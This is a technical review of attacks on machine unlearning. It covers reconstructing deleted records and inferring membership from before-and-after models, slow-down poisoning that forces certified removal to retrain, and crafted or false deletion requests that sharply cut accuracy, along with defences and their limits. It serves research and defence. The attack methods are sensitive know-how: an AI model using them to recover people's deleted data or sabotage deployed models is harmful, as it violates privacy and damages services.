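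For other measures of error, Bertran and colleagues use an approximation. Let ℓ be the loss, which measures the model's error on a record. At the original weights, the gradients of the loss on all the training records add up to zero, so those of the retained records add up to minus the gradient of the deleted one. One step of Newton's method, which treats the loss as a quadratic curve, then leads approximately to the new weights:

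nH(β⁺ − β⁻) ≈ −∇ℓ(β⁺; x, y).

Here n is the number of records and H is the average curvature of the loss, which the attacker estimates from public data. The attacker can therefore roughly recover the gradient of the deleted record's loss from the change in the weights. In a linear classifier, this gradient is a multiple of x for each label. The attacker can also identify the correct label, because it is the only one whose constant term has a negative entry in the gradient. The entry for each label is the probability the model gave that label, minus 1 if the label is correct. For example, if the model gave three labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second was correct, the entries are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1.

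On three image collections (handwritten digits, clothing and the CIFAR-10 photographs), the reconstructions were closer to the deleted images than those picked by a baseline, which chooses the public image on which the two models' outputs differ most. On one kind of income classifier, a support vector machine using random features, the attack only matched that baseline. The CIFAR-10 models classified only 40% to 50% of new images correctly.

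These results don't carry over directly to deep networks. The approximation assumes that the new weights lie near the old ones, which is reasonable for models whose training problem has a single best solution. Two training runs of a deep network can produce very different weights even on the same data, and the difference then reflects mainly the randomness of training.

A provider who uses approximate unlearning removes that obstacle for the attacker. Most approximate methods take a few small steps from the original parameters, raising the loss on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. *WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) points out that the change in the parameters is then roughly a mixture of gradients from the two sets. The paper's reconstruction attack removes from this change the directions in which the new model's gradients mostly lie, since these probably come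 from retained records. It then searches for an image whose gradient matches what remains.

Their defence, also called WARP, uses the fact that many different parameter settings give a neural network the same outputs. For instance, 3 · max(0, 2x) and 0.3 · max(0, 20x) are equal for every x, although their weights differ. WARP alternates the unlearning steps with moves between equivalent or nearly equivalent settings. It uses moves that shrink the gradients of the forget set and take the parameters further from their original values, with little effect on the outputs for retained records.

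The next table shows its effect on membership inference against six approximate unlearning methods. Each figure is the probability that the attack ranks a random deleted record above a random unused one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first two columns of results are for an attacker who sees only outputs, and the last is for one who reads both models' parameters.

| Unlearning method | All deleted records, without → with WARP | Most memorised 1% | All deleted records, parameters visible |
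|---|---|---|---|
| NGP | 0.545 → 0.516 | 0.649 → 0.598 | 0.642 → 0.614 |
| SCRUB | 0.543 → 0.526 | 0.710 → 0.610 | 0.700 → 0.657 |
| PGU | 0.636 → 0.631 | 0.910 → 0.875 | 0.659 → 0.533 |
| SalUn | 0.572 → 0.565 | 0.910 → 0.826 | 0.721 → 0.705 |
| SF | 0.509 → 0.506 | 0.518 → 0.501 | 0.670 → 0.629 |
| BT | 0.725 → 0.661 | 0.902 → 0.865 | 0.938 → 0.907 |

WARP lowered every figure in the table and reduced accuracy by at most about one percentage point, but several methods still leak badly. The paper claims that WARP reduces the attacker's advantage by up to 92% when the parameters are visible. The largest reduction in the table is 79%, for PGU, where the attacker's advantage over guessing fell from 0.159 to 0.033. For SCRUB, WARP slightly increased the attack's success at false-positive rates below one in a thousand.

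In the reconstruction test on ImageNet photographs that the provider had unlearned with NGP, WARP increased the typical pixel error from about 29% to 43% of the brightness range. The reconstructions were already rough without WARP, even though the attacker knew the correct label. WARP cannot protect an ordinary linear regression, because changing the weights changes the predictions.

### Comparing outputs

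Attackers who cannot read the parameters can compare the models' outputs. Chen and colleagues described the first such membership attack, U-Leak, in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020). Its classifier is trained using a stand-in model and several unlearned versions of that model, according to *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024).

In tests on five datasets, U-Leak often outperformed ordinary membership inference, especially on models that generalised well. Such a model produces similar outputs for training records and new ones, so a single output reveals little about membership, but a change in output between the original and unlearned models can still point to the deleted record.

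U-Leak also worked when the provider deleted a group of records together or added new records at the same time. One proposed defence is to return only the predicted label, but the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a later attack that works despite it. The attacker queries both models repeatedly, adding more noise to the record until the predicted labels change. Changing a model's prediction usually takes more noise if the model was trained on the record, so the amount of noise gives the attacker some of the information that the hidden probabilities would have given.

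Gao and colleagues object that attacks built on trained classifiers work well but don't show what causes the leak. They use simpler rules and define two goals for an attacker who can query both the model from before a deletion and the model from after it. In deletion inference, the attacker receives two random training records and must say which one the provider deleted, so guessing succeeds half the time. In deletion reconstruction, the attacker receives no records and must produce one close to the deleted record. Reconstruction is at least as hard as inference, since an attacker who can reconstruct the deleted record can check which of two candidates is closer to the reconstruction.

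Their rule for deletion inference is to choose the record whose loss rises more. Suppose training always finds the model with the lowest total loss. Let R⁺ and R⁻ be the total losses of the old and new models on the retained records, and d⁺ and d⁻ their losses on the deleted one. The new model is the best for the retained records, so R⁻ ≤ R⁺. The old model is the best for all the records together, so R⁺ + d⁺ ≤ R⁻ + d⁻. Rearranging gives

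d⁻ − d⁺ ≥ R⁺ − R⁻ ≥ 0.

The loss on the deleted record rises by at least as much as the total loss on the retained records falls. The loss on an individual retained record can still rise more than the loss on the deleted record, in which case the rule fails.

With full retraining, the rule identified the deleted record 99.8% of the time for linear regressions on two datasets of about 500 records, one of house prices and one of diabetes cases. For small neural networks on the same data, the success rates were 80.4% and 72.2%. For classifiers, they ranged from 54.2% for a neural network on a wine dataset to 100% for decision trees on all four datasets. Gao and colleagues also deleted 100 images at once from networks trained on 15,000 to 29,540 CIFAR images. The rule still identified the deleted image in most pairs, so deleting records in batches is a weaker defence against inference than against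 reconstruction from a regression.

The reconstruction attack targets a nearest-neighbour classifier, from which a provider can delete records perfectly. The attacker queries it with a stock of similar images before and after the deletion, and keeps the images whose predicted label changes. The deleted image was the nearest neighbour of each kept image, so the kept images tend to resemble it. The attacker then reconstructs it by taking their most common value at each pixel.

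The test used handwritten characters from 30 languages, with the language as the label. The attack rebuilt 40 of 100 deleted characters, and the classifier assigned 35 of these to the correct language. An attack on the original model alone achieved this for only one character. Gao and colleagues show that differential privacy with strong parameters rules out all of their attacks, although it usually makes the model less accurate for the same amount of data.

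### Deleted text

The same comparison can recover deleted sentences. A bigram language model estimates how likely each word is to follow the one before it by counting word pairs in its training text. Suppose "has" appears ten times, nine times before "asthma" and once before "epilepsy". After the provider deletes the sentence about epilepsy, the probability of "epilepsy" after "has" drops from 10% to zero. Other pairs in the deleted sentence usually become less likely too, so an attacker can link the pairs whose probabilities fell. Gao and colleagues recovered complete deleted sentences from bigram models and trigram models, which use the two preceding words.

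*Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu and Pang, 2025) compares a large language model with a version that the provider has retrained from scratch without the deleted text. The attacker generates text with the new model but steers it with signals from the old one. As in the bigram case, if the old model gives a continuation a much higher probability than the new one does, the deleted text may be the reason. The attack recovered deleted data in experiments that included a simulated set of medical diagnoses, which shows that retraining a language model does not block extraction. Because those records were simulated, it is still unclear how much an attacker would recover from real ones.

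The attack requires the old model, and Wu and Pang argue that evaluations of unlearning should assume attackers have it. The assumption is realistic for models that people can download, because the provider cannot recall the copies. A provider that offers its model only through an online service can take the old version offline, but users may already have saved its outputs.

### Records that stay in the training set

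A person who requests a deletion can also compare the two models to attack the privacy of people who did not. In *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker requests the deletion of 5% of the training data, then tests whether other records are still in the training set or were never in it. The attacker knows the model's architecture and the training and unlearning algorithms, but not the model's parameters.

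For each record, the attack computes the difference Δ between the probabilities that the new and old models give to the correct label. Δ tends to stay near zero for retained records because both models have memorised them, while the models agree less on unseen records. The attacker trains four stand-in models and produces 16 unlearned versions of each. The attacker then transforms the differences with log((1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ)), which removes the limits at −1 and 1, and fits one normal distribution to the retained records and another to the unseen ones. A record is classified as retained if its transformed value is more likely under the distribution for retained records.

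The next table compares this attack with the same procedure using only one model's probability. Half of the test records were retained and half were unseen, so guessing would score 50%. The provider unlearned records by fully retraining the model. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and All-CNN is a small image classifier.

| Data and classifier | Old model only | New model only | Both models |
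|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, All-CNN | 82.2% | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.2% | 85.8% | 93.9% |
| SVHN, All-CNN | 68.7% | 69.6% | 82.2% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 70.0% | 70.2% | 82.1% |

The second model adds 8 to 13 percentage points, but the deletion may not account for all of this. Part of the gain may come from having any second model, because two models trained on identical data would also agree on memorised records and differ on others. On CIFAR-10, retraining ResNet-18 without 5% of the data also reduced its accuracy on unseen images from 81.3% to 67.1%. This loss is large for such a small deletion, and it probably made predictions on unseen images change more than usual. The SVHN results are better evidence because accuracy there fell by less than one point.

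Xue and colleagues also offer a theorem that the second model provides extra information exactly when deletion affects the outputs for retained and unseen records differently. This is true only if the difference contains information that one model's output doesn't already reveal, a condition the proof adds in passing.

Training with differential privacy reduced the attack's accuracy to between 51% and 53%, but it also lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 33 to 43 points. Stopping training early reduced classifier accuracy less on SVHN. Training All-CNN for 10 passes through the data instead of 200 lowered its accuracy from 92.8% to 87.7% and the attack's from 82.2% to 62.7%. On CIFAR-10, however, the attack was still about 81% accurate after 10 passes. Differential privacy also protects retained records less as the provider publishes more models, because each new model depends on those records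 again and the values of ε add up.

### When only the later model is visible

Providers often replace the old model as soon as they unlearn the data, so an attacker may have only the new one. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that such an attacker can still infer which class of records the provider deleted. In a face-recognition system, where each class may be one person, this could identify someone who asked to be removed.

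The main attack needs no training data. For each label, the attacker starts from random noise and adjusts it until the model assigns that label as high a probability as possible. The resulting images look like noise to a person, but the model is usually confident about them if it trained on the class. For a deleted class, the highest probability the attacker can reach tends to be much lower. An attacker who can read the parameters uses gradients to adjust the image. An attacker who sees only outputs uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly alters the most successful images over many rounds.

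Zheng and colleagues tested two attacks on four image collections with ten classes each, using retraining and four approximate unlearning methods. When the provider deleted one class, the attack with access to the parameters correctly classified an average of 98.5% of classes as deleted or retained, and 99.8% after retraining. The attack using only outputs reached 77.8%. The paper compares these results with a baseline of 50%, but an attacker who answers "retained" for every class would score 90%. These results therefore support the attack that uses the parameters, but not the one that uses only outputs. With three classes deleted, always answering "retained" would score 70%, while the attack using parameters reached 91.2% and the attack using only outputs reached 75.9%. On SVHN, the attack using parameters became much less accurate when the provider deleted more than four classes.

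The leak after retraining is consistent with the certificate. The retrained model contains nothing from the deleted class, but it still has an output for that class, and the attacker can tell that the model was trained on no records with that label. The provider could remove the output, but anyone who remembered the old list of labels would notice which one was missing.

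## Forcing a certified algorithm to retrain

An attacker can slow down deletion without learning anything from it. Some certified unlearning algorithms handle most deletions with a fast approximate update and retrain the model from scratch only when the accumulated error grows too large. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022) showed that an attacker can contribute records whose deletion makes such an algorithm retrain far more often. The attack targets the certified removal algorithm of Guo and colleagues. The survey *Machine Unlearning* describes this "slow-down attack" as the first poisoning attack (one that plants harmful training records) on the efficiency of unlearning.

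### The certified removal algorithm

The algorithm trains linear models, which base each prediction on a weighted sum θᵀx of a record's features x. Without noise, training would choose the weights θ that minimise

R(θ; D) = Σ [ℓ(θᵀx, y) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²].

The sum runs over all records in the training set D, and ℓ is the loss on a record whose true label is y. The second term, called regularisation, penalises large weights. The larger λ is, the less any single record can influence the weights.

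The provider trains the model and handles deletions as follows.

1. To train, the provider draws a vector b of random numbers, one per weight, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The provider then minimises R(θ; D) + bᵀθ and sets a running error total, β, to zero.
2. To delete a forget set F, the provider computes the step Δθ = H⁻¹∇R(θ; F). Here ∇R(θ; F) is the gradient of the forget set's part of the objective. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the retain set's part, which describe its curvature.
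3. The provider adds γ · ‖X‖ · ‖Δθ‖ · ‖XΔθ‖, an upper bound on the error of this step, to β.
4. If β is still no more than σε/√(2 log(3/(2δ))), where log is the natural logarithm, the provider adds Δθ to the weights. Otherwise the provider retrains on the retain set with a new b and resets β to zero.

The step Δθ comes from an influence function, a statistical formula for how a fitted model would change if one record were added or removed. Suppose the model is a single number θ, the loss is half the squared distance to each record, and there is no regularisation or noise. For the records 2, 4 and 9, training gives their average, 5. To delete the 9, the provider takes that record's gradient, 5 − 9 = −4, and divides it by the curvature of the loss on the two retained records, which is 2. The resulting step of −2 moves θ from 5 to 3, exactly the average of 2 and 4.

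The step is exact here because the curvature of a squared loss is the same everywhere. In logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, the curvature changes with the weights, so the step is slightly off, and the error bound measures how far off it could be. The constant γ limits how fast the curvature of the loss can change. X is the matrix whose rows are the features of the retained records, scaled so that no row is longer than 1, and ‖X‖ is the most that X can stretch a vector. ‖Δθ‖ is the length of the step, and ‖XΔθ‖ is how much the step changes the weighted sums for the retained records. Both grow in proportion to the step, so a deletion that moves the weights ten times as far adds about a hundred times as much to β.

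The noise b hides this error. Retraining with b would give weights at which ∇R + b = 0 on the retain set. After a fast update, a small gradient u remains, so ∇R + b = u. This is the same as ∇R + (b − u) = 0, so the updated weights are exactly those that retraining would have produced with noise b − u instead of b. To tell updated weights from retrained ones, an attacker must distinguish normal noise from the same noise shifted by u, whose length is at most β. The limit in step 4 keeps that shift small enough for the certificate to hold.

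With noise of standard deviation σ = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the limit on β is about 0.228. The provider can make about 1,140 fast updates before retraining if each deletion adds 0.0002 to β, but only 11 if each adds 0.02. A deletion that moves the weights about ten times as far adds about a hundred times as much to β.

Guo and colleagues found retraining to be about a thousand times slower than a fast update. At that ratio, the average deletion, including its share of the retraining that ends each cycle, takes as much computation as 1.9 fast updates in the first case and 84 in the second. Even the second case takes only about a twelfth of the computation needed to retrain at every request. If every deletion exceeds the limit, however, the provider retrains each time and wastes the computation used for the fast update.

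### The slow-down attack

The attacker in Marchant and colleagues' paper controls some user accounts, which may be fake. The attacker uses them to contribute altered records before training and later asks the provider to delete those records. The attacker chooses the alterations to maximise the error bound for deleting all these records at once. This is difficult to optimise because the altered records also change the trained model, which changes the effect of deleting them.

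The attacker starts from ordinary records and keeps their labels. They calculate how each feature affects the error bound, change the features to increase the bound, and move any record outside the permitted limits back to the nearest allowed point. Ten rounds of this are enough. In most of the experiments, the attacker takes two shortcuts, maximising only the length of the step Δθ and calculating it on a model trained without the altered records. On one dataset, these shortcuts cut the attacker's computing time from 39.2 to 8.7 seconds, but they also let the provider make an average of 8.15 fast updates before retraining, compared with 6.96 under the full calculation.

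Without limits, the altered records might look suspicious to a provider who checks the data. The paper therefore requires every feature to stay within its valid range and caps the total change to each record, usually at d/20, where d is the number of features. For an image of 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, the cap is 39.2, which is enough to turn 39 black pixels white or change every pixel by 0.05.

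The next table shows how this cap affected the attack on a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s.

| Largest total change per image | Average fast updates before retraining |
|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered images) | 131 |
| 3.92 | 72.3 |
| 39.2 | 8.15 |
| 392 | 3.42 |
| 784 (no effective limit) | 3.54 |

When the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.05, the provider still managed 82.2 fast updates, although the total change could also reach 39.2. Concentrating the change in a few influential pixels is much more effective than spreading it out. With no effective limit on the changes, the images no longer looked like digits. The paper did not test whether human inspectors would notice the smaller changes.

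Marchant and colleagues consider two levels of attacker knowledge. The full-knowledge attacker can read the other users' training records and everything about the model except the noise b. The partial-knowledge attacker knows only the model's architecture and uses similar data in place of the real training records. The extra knowledge made little difference to how soon the provider had to retrain. On images of all ten digits, the provider made 18.5 fast updates before retraining under the full-knowledge attack and 19.0 under the partial-knowledge attack. On images of only 3s and 8s, the figures were 8.15 and 7.88.

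But the partial-knowledge attacker still has considerable advantages. Their substitute data was the official test set of the same image collection, and they designed the attack for the algorithm the provider used. The experiments therefore don't show how well the attack would work for someone who doesn't know how the provider trains and unlearns. Such an attacker could still contribute records influential in most linear models, but they could not calculate how close the provider is to retraining.

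### How often the provider had to retrain

The main experiments used logistic regression on four datasets, with ε = 1, δ = 0.0001 and σ = 10, which gives a limit of 2.28. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Binary-MNIST is its subset of 3s and 8s. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and HAR contains motion-sensor readings from people doing six activities. The attacker requested deletions one at a time, and the figures are averages over 100 runs. The last two columns come from a longer experiment with 500 altered records in each dataset.

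| Dataset | Altered records | Fast updates before first retraining, no attack → attack | Requests that caused retraining, no attack | Requests that caused retraining, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40 | 71.6 → 18.5 | 1.27% | 4.43% |
| Binary-MNIST | 20 | 132 → 8.15 | 0.66% | 7.69% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 119 → 38.9 | 0.78% | 2.18% |
| HAR | 20 | 42.2 → 8.95 | 2.37% | 9.37% |

In the shorter experiment, the altered records reduced the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, so a provider who monitored only accuracy would have seen nothing unusual.

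The attack also kept working after the first retraining. On Binary-MNIST, 500 deletions caused about 38 retrainings instead of three. Marchant and colleagues suggest that the rate rose somewhat over time because the attacker designed the records for a model trained only on other people's data, and the provider's model came closer to that one as the altered records were deleted. However, the attacker had to alter a larger share of the data in this longer experiment. The 500 altered images made up 4% of Binary-MNIST's roughly 12,000 training images, compared with less than 0.2% of the data in the shorter experiment.

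The paper counts retrainings but does not measure the provider's total computing time. If one retraining takes as long as a thousand fast updates, the attack on Binary-MNIST made the average deletion take about ten times as long, but the algorithm was still about thirteen times faster than retraining at every request. The attack did more damage when the algorithm used less noise. At σ = 1, with the same λ of 0.001, the attack raised the share of requests that caused retraining from 5.65% to 53.6%, so the algorithm saved less than half the time needed to retrain at every request.

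Some settings were inefficient even without an attacker. At σ = 10 and λ = 0.00001, every deletion caused retraining. Setting σ = 1 and λ = 0.0001 gave the most accurate Binary-MNIST classifier, but the provider averaged only 5.8 fast updates before retraining without an attack, and none under attack.

The figures without an attack assume that people delete randomly chosen, unaltered records. Cianfarani and Cohen criticise this common assumption in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026), because real requests depend on the data and on what people want. Their work concerns accuracy, but the criticism also applies to the amount of computation needed. If people with unusual records are more likely to request deletion, the provider may have to retrain more often than these figures suggest, even without an attack.

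### Why the certificate remains valid

The slow-down attack forces the provider to retrain more often, but it never makes the provider publish a model that violates the certificate. The error bound holds for any records, including those an attacker has designed, and the provider retrains whenever the total passes the limit. Every published model therefore either comes from retraining or has an error small enough for the noise to hide.

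An attacker can force retraining without increasing the actual error, because the algorithm retrains when its upper bound on the error passes the limit. A tighter bound would allow more fast updates with the same noise. Guo and colleagues therefore use a bound that depends on the particular dataset, since one that covers every possible dataset would be much looser. But this makes the running time depend on the data too, which lets the attacker influence it.

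A provider who chose certified removal to save computation can thus lose most of that saving even though the privacy proof remains correct. The provider has also given up some accuracy, because the noise and regularisation that allow more fast updates generally reduce it. Marchant and colleagues argue that theories of unlearning should consider indistinguishability, computation and accuracy together.

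The attack can still harm privacy indirectly if the provider cannot afford to retrain. If the provider postpones deletions, personal data stays in the model longer, but the GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay". If the provider publishes the fast update without retraining, the certificate no longer applies.

### Limiting the influence of each record

Stronger regularisation (a larger λ) makes the model less sensitive to each record. The formulas in Marchant and colleagues' paper imply that a single deletion can increase β by at most roughly a constant divided by λ²n, where n is the number of records. Increasing λ tenfold or n a hundredfold therefore lowers this bound a hundredfold.

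On Binary-MNIST, raising λ from 0.001 to 0.01 increased the number of fast updates under attack from 8.15 to 512, more than the 132 achieved at the lower setting without an attack. The attacker also needed 600 altered images, about 5% of the training set. According to the paper, altered records always made up less than 1% of the data, but this case appears to be an exception. The defence reduced the classifier's accuracy from 95.4% to 92.6%, which affects every user of the model whether or not an attack occurs.

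The provider could instead limit only the most influential records. If no deletion could add more than 0.002 to β, a limit of 0.228 on β would guarantee 114 fast updates whatever the attacker did. But some genuine records, such as those of patients with a rare disease, are influential, and excluding them would make the model worse for similar people. Anomaly detectors may also miss altered records that differ only slightly from real ones.

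*FedMUA* (2025) proposes a similar defence for federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model by sending a server updates computed on their own data. The attack it studies uses unlearning requests to damage the model. In the first rounds of training, the malicious clients sent much larger updates than the others, so the server can identify and shrink those updates. In certified removal, the provider would have to apply such a cap during training. Shrinking the step Δθ when a deletion request arrives would leave part of the record's influence in the model, so the certificate would no longer hold.

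### Rate limits and fixed running times

A provider can also limit how often unlearning runs. *FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025), an unlearning method for federated learning, includes a rate limit because malicious clients could otherwise trigger unlearning repeatedly, wasting resources and preventing the shared model from converging. The server starts unlearning when it detects a malicious client, so a short delay does not postpone anyone's erasure request.

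When people request deletions themselves, a rate limit makes them wait. A per-account limit would not stop an attacker with twenty fake accounts, who could use them to delete the twenty altered Binary-MNIST records. A limit on total requests would make honest users queue behind the attacker. The provider could also collect requests and retrain at most once a week, for example. This caps the computing needed for retraining, but records would stay in the published model for up to a week after someone asks to delete them.

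Rate limits may also protect the model's quality. *FIT to Forget* (2026) likens a burst of unlearning requests to a denial-of-service attack on a large language model, because repeated updates can make the model forget far more than the data it was asked to remove.

Another option is an algorithm whose running time does not depend on the records. Exact formulas exist for a few models, including linear regression, where γ is zero and the influence step has no error. An attacker cannot slow these down, but most neural networks have no such formula. Some approximate methods for neural networks run for a fixed number of steps and never retrain, but the ones that Marchant and colleagues discuss have no guarantee. Altered records could leave such a method with a larger error than usual, so the provider would finish on time but might not remove the data properly. Certified methods with a fixed number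 of steps, such as noisy gradient descent, must add enough noise for the worst case they allow, which can reduce accuracy.

Lu and colleagues' system-aware algorithm does no computation to delete records it never stored, but it assumes a weaker attacker. An attacker who contributes data could also submit unusual inputs, which the algorithm is more likely to keep.

### Spreading deletions across shards

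Sharding's running time also depends on the requests, because the provider retrains every shard that contains a deleted record. An attacker who deletes one record from each of ten shards forces the provider to retrain all ten.

*IDSISA* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) groups records that people are likely to delete together, in order to reduce the number of affected shards. This works best when the deleted records resemble one another. When the forget set contained 500 photographs spread evenly over the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the provider had to retrain eight of ten shards, compared with all ten under random grouping. An attacker can therefore prevent much of the saving by contributing varied records.

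Their method also improves accuracy by training each replacement model partly to imitate the models from unaffected shards. If somebody later deletes a record from one of those shards, its influence may remain in the models that imitated that shard's model. The provider must also retrain those models and any that learned from them. S K and colleagues prove that this retraining keeps deleted records out of the computation of every model, which is a different guarantee from the (ε, δ) certificate. They acknowledge that a single request may require retraining every shard's model.

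An attacker with one record in each of ten shards could exploit this by requesting their deletion one at a time. After the first deletion, the model for shard 1 imitates the other nine. Deleting a record from shard 2 then requires retraining the models for shards 2 and 1, and deleting one from shard 3 requires retraining those for shards 3, 2 and 1. By the tenth request, the provider would have retrained models 55 times (1 + 2 + … + 10), compared with ten times if the models did not imitate one another.

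## Deletion requests that damage the model

An attacker can also use deletion requests to damage a model's predictions. The attacker can ask the provider to delete records that were never in the training data, so that the provider subtracts an influence the model never had. Or the attacker can contribute harmful records along with camouflage records that cancel their effect, then request deletion of only the camouflage. Retraining from scratch prevents the first attack but not the second, which leaves the harmful records in the training data.

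### Deleting records that were never there

Suppose a provider stores only the average salary of 100 people, which is 50,000 euros, and deletes salaries by subtraction, as in the earlier averaging example. This works if the deleted salary was in the data. But if someone asks the provider to delete a salary of 1,000,000 euros that was never included, the average falls to about 40,400 euros. The provider no longer has the individual salaries, so it cannot tell that the request is false.

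In *Unlearn and Burn*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, Huang and colleagues used false requests against image classifiers. The provider in their experiments unlearns by gradient ascent, which changes the parameters in the direction that raises the model's loss on the submitted images. With parameters θ, a step size η and a forget set F, one step gives

θ′ = θ + η∇L(θ; F).

A genuine deletion request usually leads to a small step. The model has learned the image and may give its label a probability of 99%, so the gradient is small. If an attacker alters the image until the model gives that label a probability of only 1%, the gradient can become about a hundred times as large.

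A long step harms other images because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Training has already brought the loss on the retained records close to a minimum, so a short step in any direction barely raises it. For a step s, the rise is roughly ½sᵀHs, where the matrix H is the curvature of the loss on the retained records. In this approximation, a step ten times as long in the same direction raises the loss a hundred times as much, and the rise is greatest in the directions where the loss curves most.

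The attacker therefore looks for images whose deletion would move the model's parameters far in a harmful direction. The attacker starts with real training images and changes them gradually to raise the loss on the retained records after unlearning. An attacker who can read the parameters calculates each change by differentiating through the unlearning step. The finished images look almost the same as the originals to a person.

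Huang and colleagues report that, with full access to the model, their attack reduced test accuracy to 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. These are worst cases across several forget sets and search settings. For deletion requests of ten ImageNet images, test accuracy fell by 34.6 percentage points on average and 78.4 at most. With 100 images, the attack succeeded almost every time. The attacker could also sharply reduce accuracy on a single chosen CIFAR-10 class, while the other classes lost less than 10 points.

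The experiments tested unlearning by gradient ascent alone, gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retained records, and gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on those records. The extra training and the penalty gave almost no protection. With 20 altered images, the largest fall in accuracy on retained CIFAR-10 records was 95.1 points for gradient ascent alone, 93.6 with the extra training and 94.0 with the penalty.

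The small size of the requests probably explains this. For a forget set of up to 100 images, the provider took only one step. Before that step, the model's outputs were the same as the original model's, so the penalty had no effect. The retained records also had little effect, because the model already fit them. A method that took many small steps might resist better.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, criticise earlier attacks for fixing the target in advance, handling several targets inefficiently and giving unstable results. Their attack, DDPA, looks for points where the loss is approximately convex and builds a simplex (a triangle generalised to many dimensions) that covers as much of the parameter space as possible. They derive the proportion of the usable parameter space that the simplex covers.

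### Searching without access to the parameters

An attacker who cannot read the parameters can search by trial and error. They add a small random change to the images, subtract the same change from another copy, and compare the model's loss on the retained records after the provider unlearns each version. The comparison shows which direction does more harm and by how much, so the attacker changes the images in that direction and tries again. Attackers are more likely to find a damaging request if they run several searches in parallel and drop the weaker ones.

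Huang and colleagues call this a black-box attack. The attacker can't see the model's parameters but still needs a lot of help from the provider. For each comparison, the provider must unlearn two trial requests, starting from the same original model each time, and reveal the resulting loss. A search of 1,000 steps therefore needs at least 2,000 trial deletions. A provider that applied each request to its live model wouldn't normally allow this.

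The black-box attack's headline results are test accuracies of 8.5% on CIFAR-10 and 1.3% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure doesn't match the detailed results in the preprint, where test accuracy fell by at most 38 points from about 87%, which would leave the model right about half the time. On ImageNet, the largest fall was 86 points, but the results varied widely, and deletion requests of 10 to 50 images lowered accuracy by 50 to 62 points on average.

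An attacker can avoid the trial deletions by preparing the images on a stand-in model. Huang and colleagues designed ten images on their own classifier, and requesting their deletion from another model lowered its accuracy on retained CIFAR-10 records by an average of 48.4 points. Larger requests worked much less well, and 100 images lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. Knowing the exact unlearning method mattered less when the attacker had full access to the model. Images designed for one of the three methods still lowered accuracy by at least 91 points under either of the others.

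### Why the certificate gives no protection

The definition of certified removal covers only records in the training set D, so even an algorithm with a perfect certificate can fail when asked to delete a record that is not in D. Huang and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier with the labels +1 and −1. Its weights are h = Σyx, the sum of all training inputs, each multiplied by its label, and it predicts the sign of hᵀx. To delete a record, the provider subtracts yx from h, which gives exactly the weights that retraining without that record would give.

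For example, suppose there are 10,000 training records whose inputs are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The score y·hᵀx is then 1 for every record, so the classifier labels them all correctly, and h has length 100. The attacker asks to delete 1,500 records but first shifts each input by 0.1 so that its yx points slightly more towards h. The provider therefore subtracts an extra 1,500 × 0.1 = 150 units in the direction of h, which is only 100 units long. The score of every retained record falls from 1 to −0.5, and the classifier mislabels all 8,500 of them. Deleting the unaltered records would have left those scores at 1.

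The attacker needs to know h and the records in the request, but nothing about the retained records. The proof assumes far more features than records, a setting in which the classifier predicts new inputs poorly. The proof therefore explains how the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed on a useful model.

Retraining from scratch is immune to false requests, because removing a record from data that doesn't contain it changes nothing. Guo and colleagues' algorithm has a partial safeguard for the same reason. In logistic regression, a false request that moves the weights far adds so much to the running error total that the provider retrains, which removes the request's effect. In linear regression that total never grows, so a false request doesn't trigger retraining and its change to the weights remains.

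### Checking requests against the training data

A provider could store a fingerprint of every training image and reject any deletion request whose image doesn't match one exactly. This would block altered images, but it would also turn away people whose own copy has changed slightly, for instance because an app compressed it.

Huang and colleagues therefore tested six checks that tolerate small differences. Four are image hashes (average, perceptual, difference and wavelet hashing), which reduce an image to a short code that stays nearly the same when the image changes slightly. The fifth, LPIPS, compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images. The sixth measures the distance between their pixels, so the provider must keep the images themselves.

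A score measured how well each check separated the attacker's images from honest copies saved as JPEG files, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Most scores were above 0.7 when the attacker altered images without limit, but they often fell well below 0.5 when the attacker kept the alterations small. The altered images were then closer to the originals than the honest copies were, so a threshold strict enough to reject the attacker would have rejected honest users first. LPIPS was highly effective against unlimited alterations but was the worst of the six checks against small ones. Keeping the alterations small made the attack only slightly less damaging.

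The provider can also find the stored image closest to the submitted one and unlearn that instead, so the attacker's alterations have no effect. But the attacker can still choose which images to delete. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of ten CIFAR-10 training images and unlearned each set by gradient ascent. The worst set raised the error on retained records to 30.9%, compared with 3.8% for an ordinary set. A more systematic search might find worse sets. Using the closest match also lets someone delete another person's record by submitting a similar picture, unless the provider checks who contributed that record.

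Genuine requests can do more harm if the attacker also designs the records. *Attack by Unlearning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes an attack on graph neural networks, which make predictions about the members of a network, such as user accounts, partly from their connections. The attacker adds fake members before training and later requests their deletion. On the Pubmed benchmark, with fakes equal to 5% of the original members, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 24.4% after the provider unlearned them with an approximate method. Deleting randomly generated fakes left accuracy at 77.8%.

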